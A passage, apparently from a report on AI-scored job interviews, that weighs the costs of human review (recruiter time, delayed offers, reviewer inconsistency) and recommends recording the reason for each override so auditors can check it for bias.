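| Human interview on request | Problems that the candidate notices | Problems that the candidate can't see | 17 hours |
| Auditing 299 interviews | Repeated faults, differences between groups | Most individual errors | 50 hours |

Human review should start with approving the questions, which takes little effort and prevents some errors that nobody can repair later. Someone still needs to read transcripts before candidates are rejected, because the answer to a good question can be scored wrongly. An employer that can't spare 133 hours for this could read the transcripts near the cut-off and a random sample of the other rejections, and offer everyone a human interview. This would still miss some wrongly rejected candidates, and the employer should use the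 random sample to estimate how many.

Human review takes up recruiters' time and can also delay offers, as it did in the Philippine experiment. Employers can lose good candidates who accept another job while they wait. Audits don't add this delay because auditors can work after the decisions are made, but they help future candidates more than current ones.

Reviewers also add their own inconsistency. Avery and colleagues found several cognitive biases in recruiters' assessments of interviews that they did not find in the AI's. Suppose two recruiters split 100 borderline rejections at random, and one reverses 30% of theirs while the other reverses 10%. Together they reverse 20 rejections on average, but a candidate assigned to the first recruiter is three times as likely to have the rejection reversed. The employer can detect this by giving both recruiters some of the same transcripts, though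 those transcripts must then be read twice.

More overrides don't necessarily mean better hiring. Roy and colleagues cite 2018 research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li that linked managers' exceptions to a job test's recommendations with employees leaving sooner. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest reviewing overrides for bias. For such a review, a recruiter who changes a result should record whether they are correcting the AI's interpretation of an answer, adding evidence from a new conversation or making an exception to the rules. If the record shows only that the candidate passed, an auditor can't tell whether the recruiter corrected a mistake or did the candidate a favour.
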